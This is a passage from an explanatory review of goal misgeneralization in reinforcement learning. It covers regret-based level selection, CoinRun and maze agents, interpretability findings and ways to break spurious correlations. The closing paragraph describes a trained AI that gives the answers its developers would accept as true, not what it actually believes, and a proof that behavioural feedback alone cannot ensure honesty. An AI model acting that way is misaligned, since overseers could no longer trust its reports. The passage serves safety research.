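The cost of the proxy in a separating level is 43 points however rare such levels are. A teacher program that looks for high regret should therefore find these levels and repeat them until the agent goes for the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this into a second theorem. If the agent observes the whole level, a single policy could play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε in each level, and so also in any mixture q of levels:

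$$\max_{\xi}\,\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\xi)\le\varepsilon\ \ \Rightarrow\ \ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim q}\big[\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\xi)\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

The two theorems assume different things about training, which makes the contrast between them look sharper than it is. A policy within ε of the best average has an average regret of at most ε/p on the separating levels, so uniform randomization would also be safe if training were precise enough. The second theorem assumes that training comes within ε of the best in every level, which is much harder.

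The guarantee also assumes that the simulator can produce separating levels and that the reward is correct in them. It weakens if the agent can't observe everything about the level. Some regret may then be unavoidable, as when the prize is behind one of two identical doors, and the teacher can keep choosing levels with that regret.

Abdel Sadek's team tested the idea in three small grid worlds modelled on Langosco's, varying the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%. With uniform randomization, agents pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. Training up to 7.5 times as long helped only slightly. The regret-based methods, Robust PLR and ACCEL, generally learned the right goal from smaller shares. In the world with cheese in a corner, every tested version of these methods succeeded at 1%. ACCEL was very robust at every share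 above zero when given the true best score for each level.

That true score came from a program that solved each maze, and such a program is rarely available. The practical estimate, similar to MaxMC, relies on the agent's own best score so far. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than uniform randomization in the world of keys and chests. An agent with the wrong habits seldom gets a high score there by chance, so the estimate understates how much better it could do. Learnability could have the same weakness, since it is zero for a maze in which the agent always runs to the corner and never reaches the cheese. Abdel Sadek's team notes that nobody had studied such methods for this purpose.

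When there were no separating levels to start with, the regret methods also failed, unless ACCEL's edits were allowed to create them by moving the cheese. In that case, the agents learned the right goal. When the teacher chose levels for the lowest raw score, it filled most of its store with mazes in which the mouse couldn't reach the cheese, and the agents didn't learn to play even the ordinary levels.

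On simulated four-legged robots, choosing terrain by success rate worked at least as well as estimating regret. Preventing agents from learning the wrong goal is a better reason to use regret, but so far the evidence comes from three grid worlds. One of them was also built to mislead the agent, which had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish. The agent's input repeated the dish's position six times and included the cheese's only once. When the input included each position once, even uniform randomization was fairly robust with few levels that separated the cheese from the dish.

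### Is it a goal or just a feature?

An agent that seems to want to reach the corner may only be responding to a particular pattern of pixels. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this possibility for the choice between the red line and the yellow gem, training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. Colour images have red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in the first two. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the agents' preferences mainly to the channel through which each agent happened to detect its target. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents chose the line, which made them appear to prefer shape over colour. Changing only the random numbers used in training could reverse an agent's preference.

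In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco's networks, which steered a mouse through mazes and had been trained with cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the mouse reached the cheese 71% of the time, and was more likely to do so when the cheese was close. Eleven of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the cheese's position, and changing a single number in one of them could send the mouse somewhere else. The network had therefore learned to represent where the cheese was, but whether it steered the mouse there depended on the maze.

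Shah's team defines goal misgeneralization without reference to the agent's internal workings. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it has the skills needed for the intended task in a new setting but behaves there in a way that fits some other task. Langosco's team proposes a statistical test of whether a path is better explained by an agent pursuing some reward or by a fixed rule that turns observations into actions. In a grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability that paths to the wrong target were goal-directed, and a 7% probability for paths that imitated a memorized route gone wrong. But the team had written programs to produce these paths, and the calculation is impractical in large environments.

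The word "goal" is useful if it helps predict what an agent will do in untested situations. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides evidence that it can. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then had each agent choose between objects in 276 different pairs. For each agent, they fitted one score per object to its choices on some of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs, although nothing in training required the choices to be consistent. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of Langosco's result, so there seems to be no general rule about which feature an agent will learn.

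### Knowing which correlations to break

If engineers knew that a CoinRun agent would confuse the coin with the end of the level, they could move the coin during training. Shah's team thinks the main difficulty is anticipating every such confusion before deployment. Any training set holds many things constant, and any of them could become part of the agent's goal. Even the researchers who created CoinRun to study generalization left the coin at the end of every level.

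Searching for high regret reduces this burden, since nobody has to name the proxy in advance, but someone still has to build a generator in which the coin can move. *CoinRun* describes another approach, letting an agent continue to learn in the new levels without any reward information. The agent learned to go for the coin, but this approach requires access to the new setting before the agent has to perform well in it. Shah's team also suggests training several models that all fit the data and asking a person whenever they disagree, though such a system may ask too often.

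The timing of the separating levels may also matter. When Brown and Young trained agents on one object and then on another, the agents often kept a preference for features of the first. This suggests that a goal learned early won't necessarily fade by itself, but separating levels might still remove it, since nothing in the second stage penalized the old preference.

Sometimes engineers can produce a situation that separates the intended goal from an unintended one, but can't reward the right behaviour in it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system trained to answer questions, including some about things its developers can't observe. The developers want it to report what it believes, but it could instead learn to give whatever answer they would judge to be true. The two goals differ only where the developers would be mistaken,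 and there their feedback would reward the wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The proof doesn't rule out methods that also examine how a system arrives at its answers.
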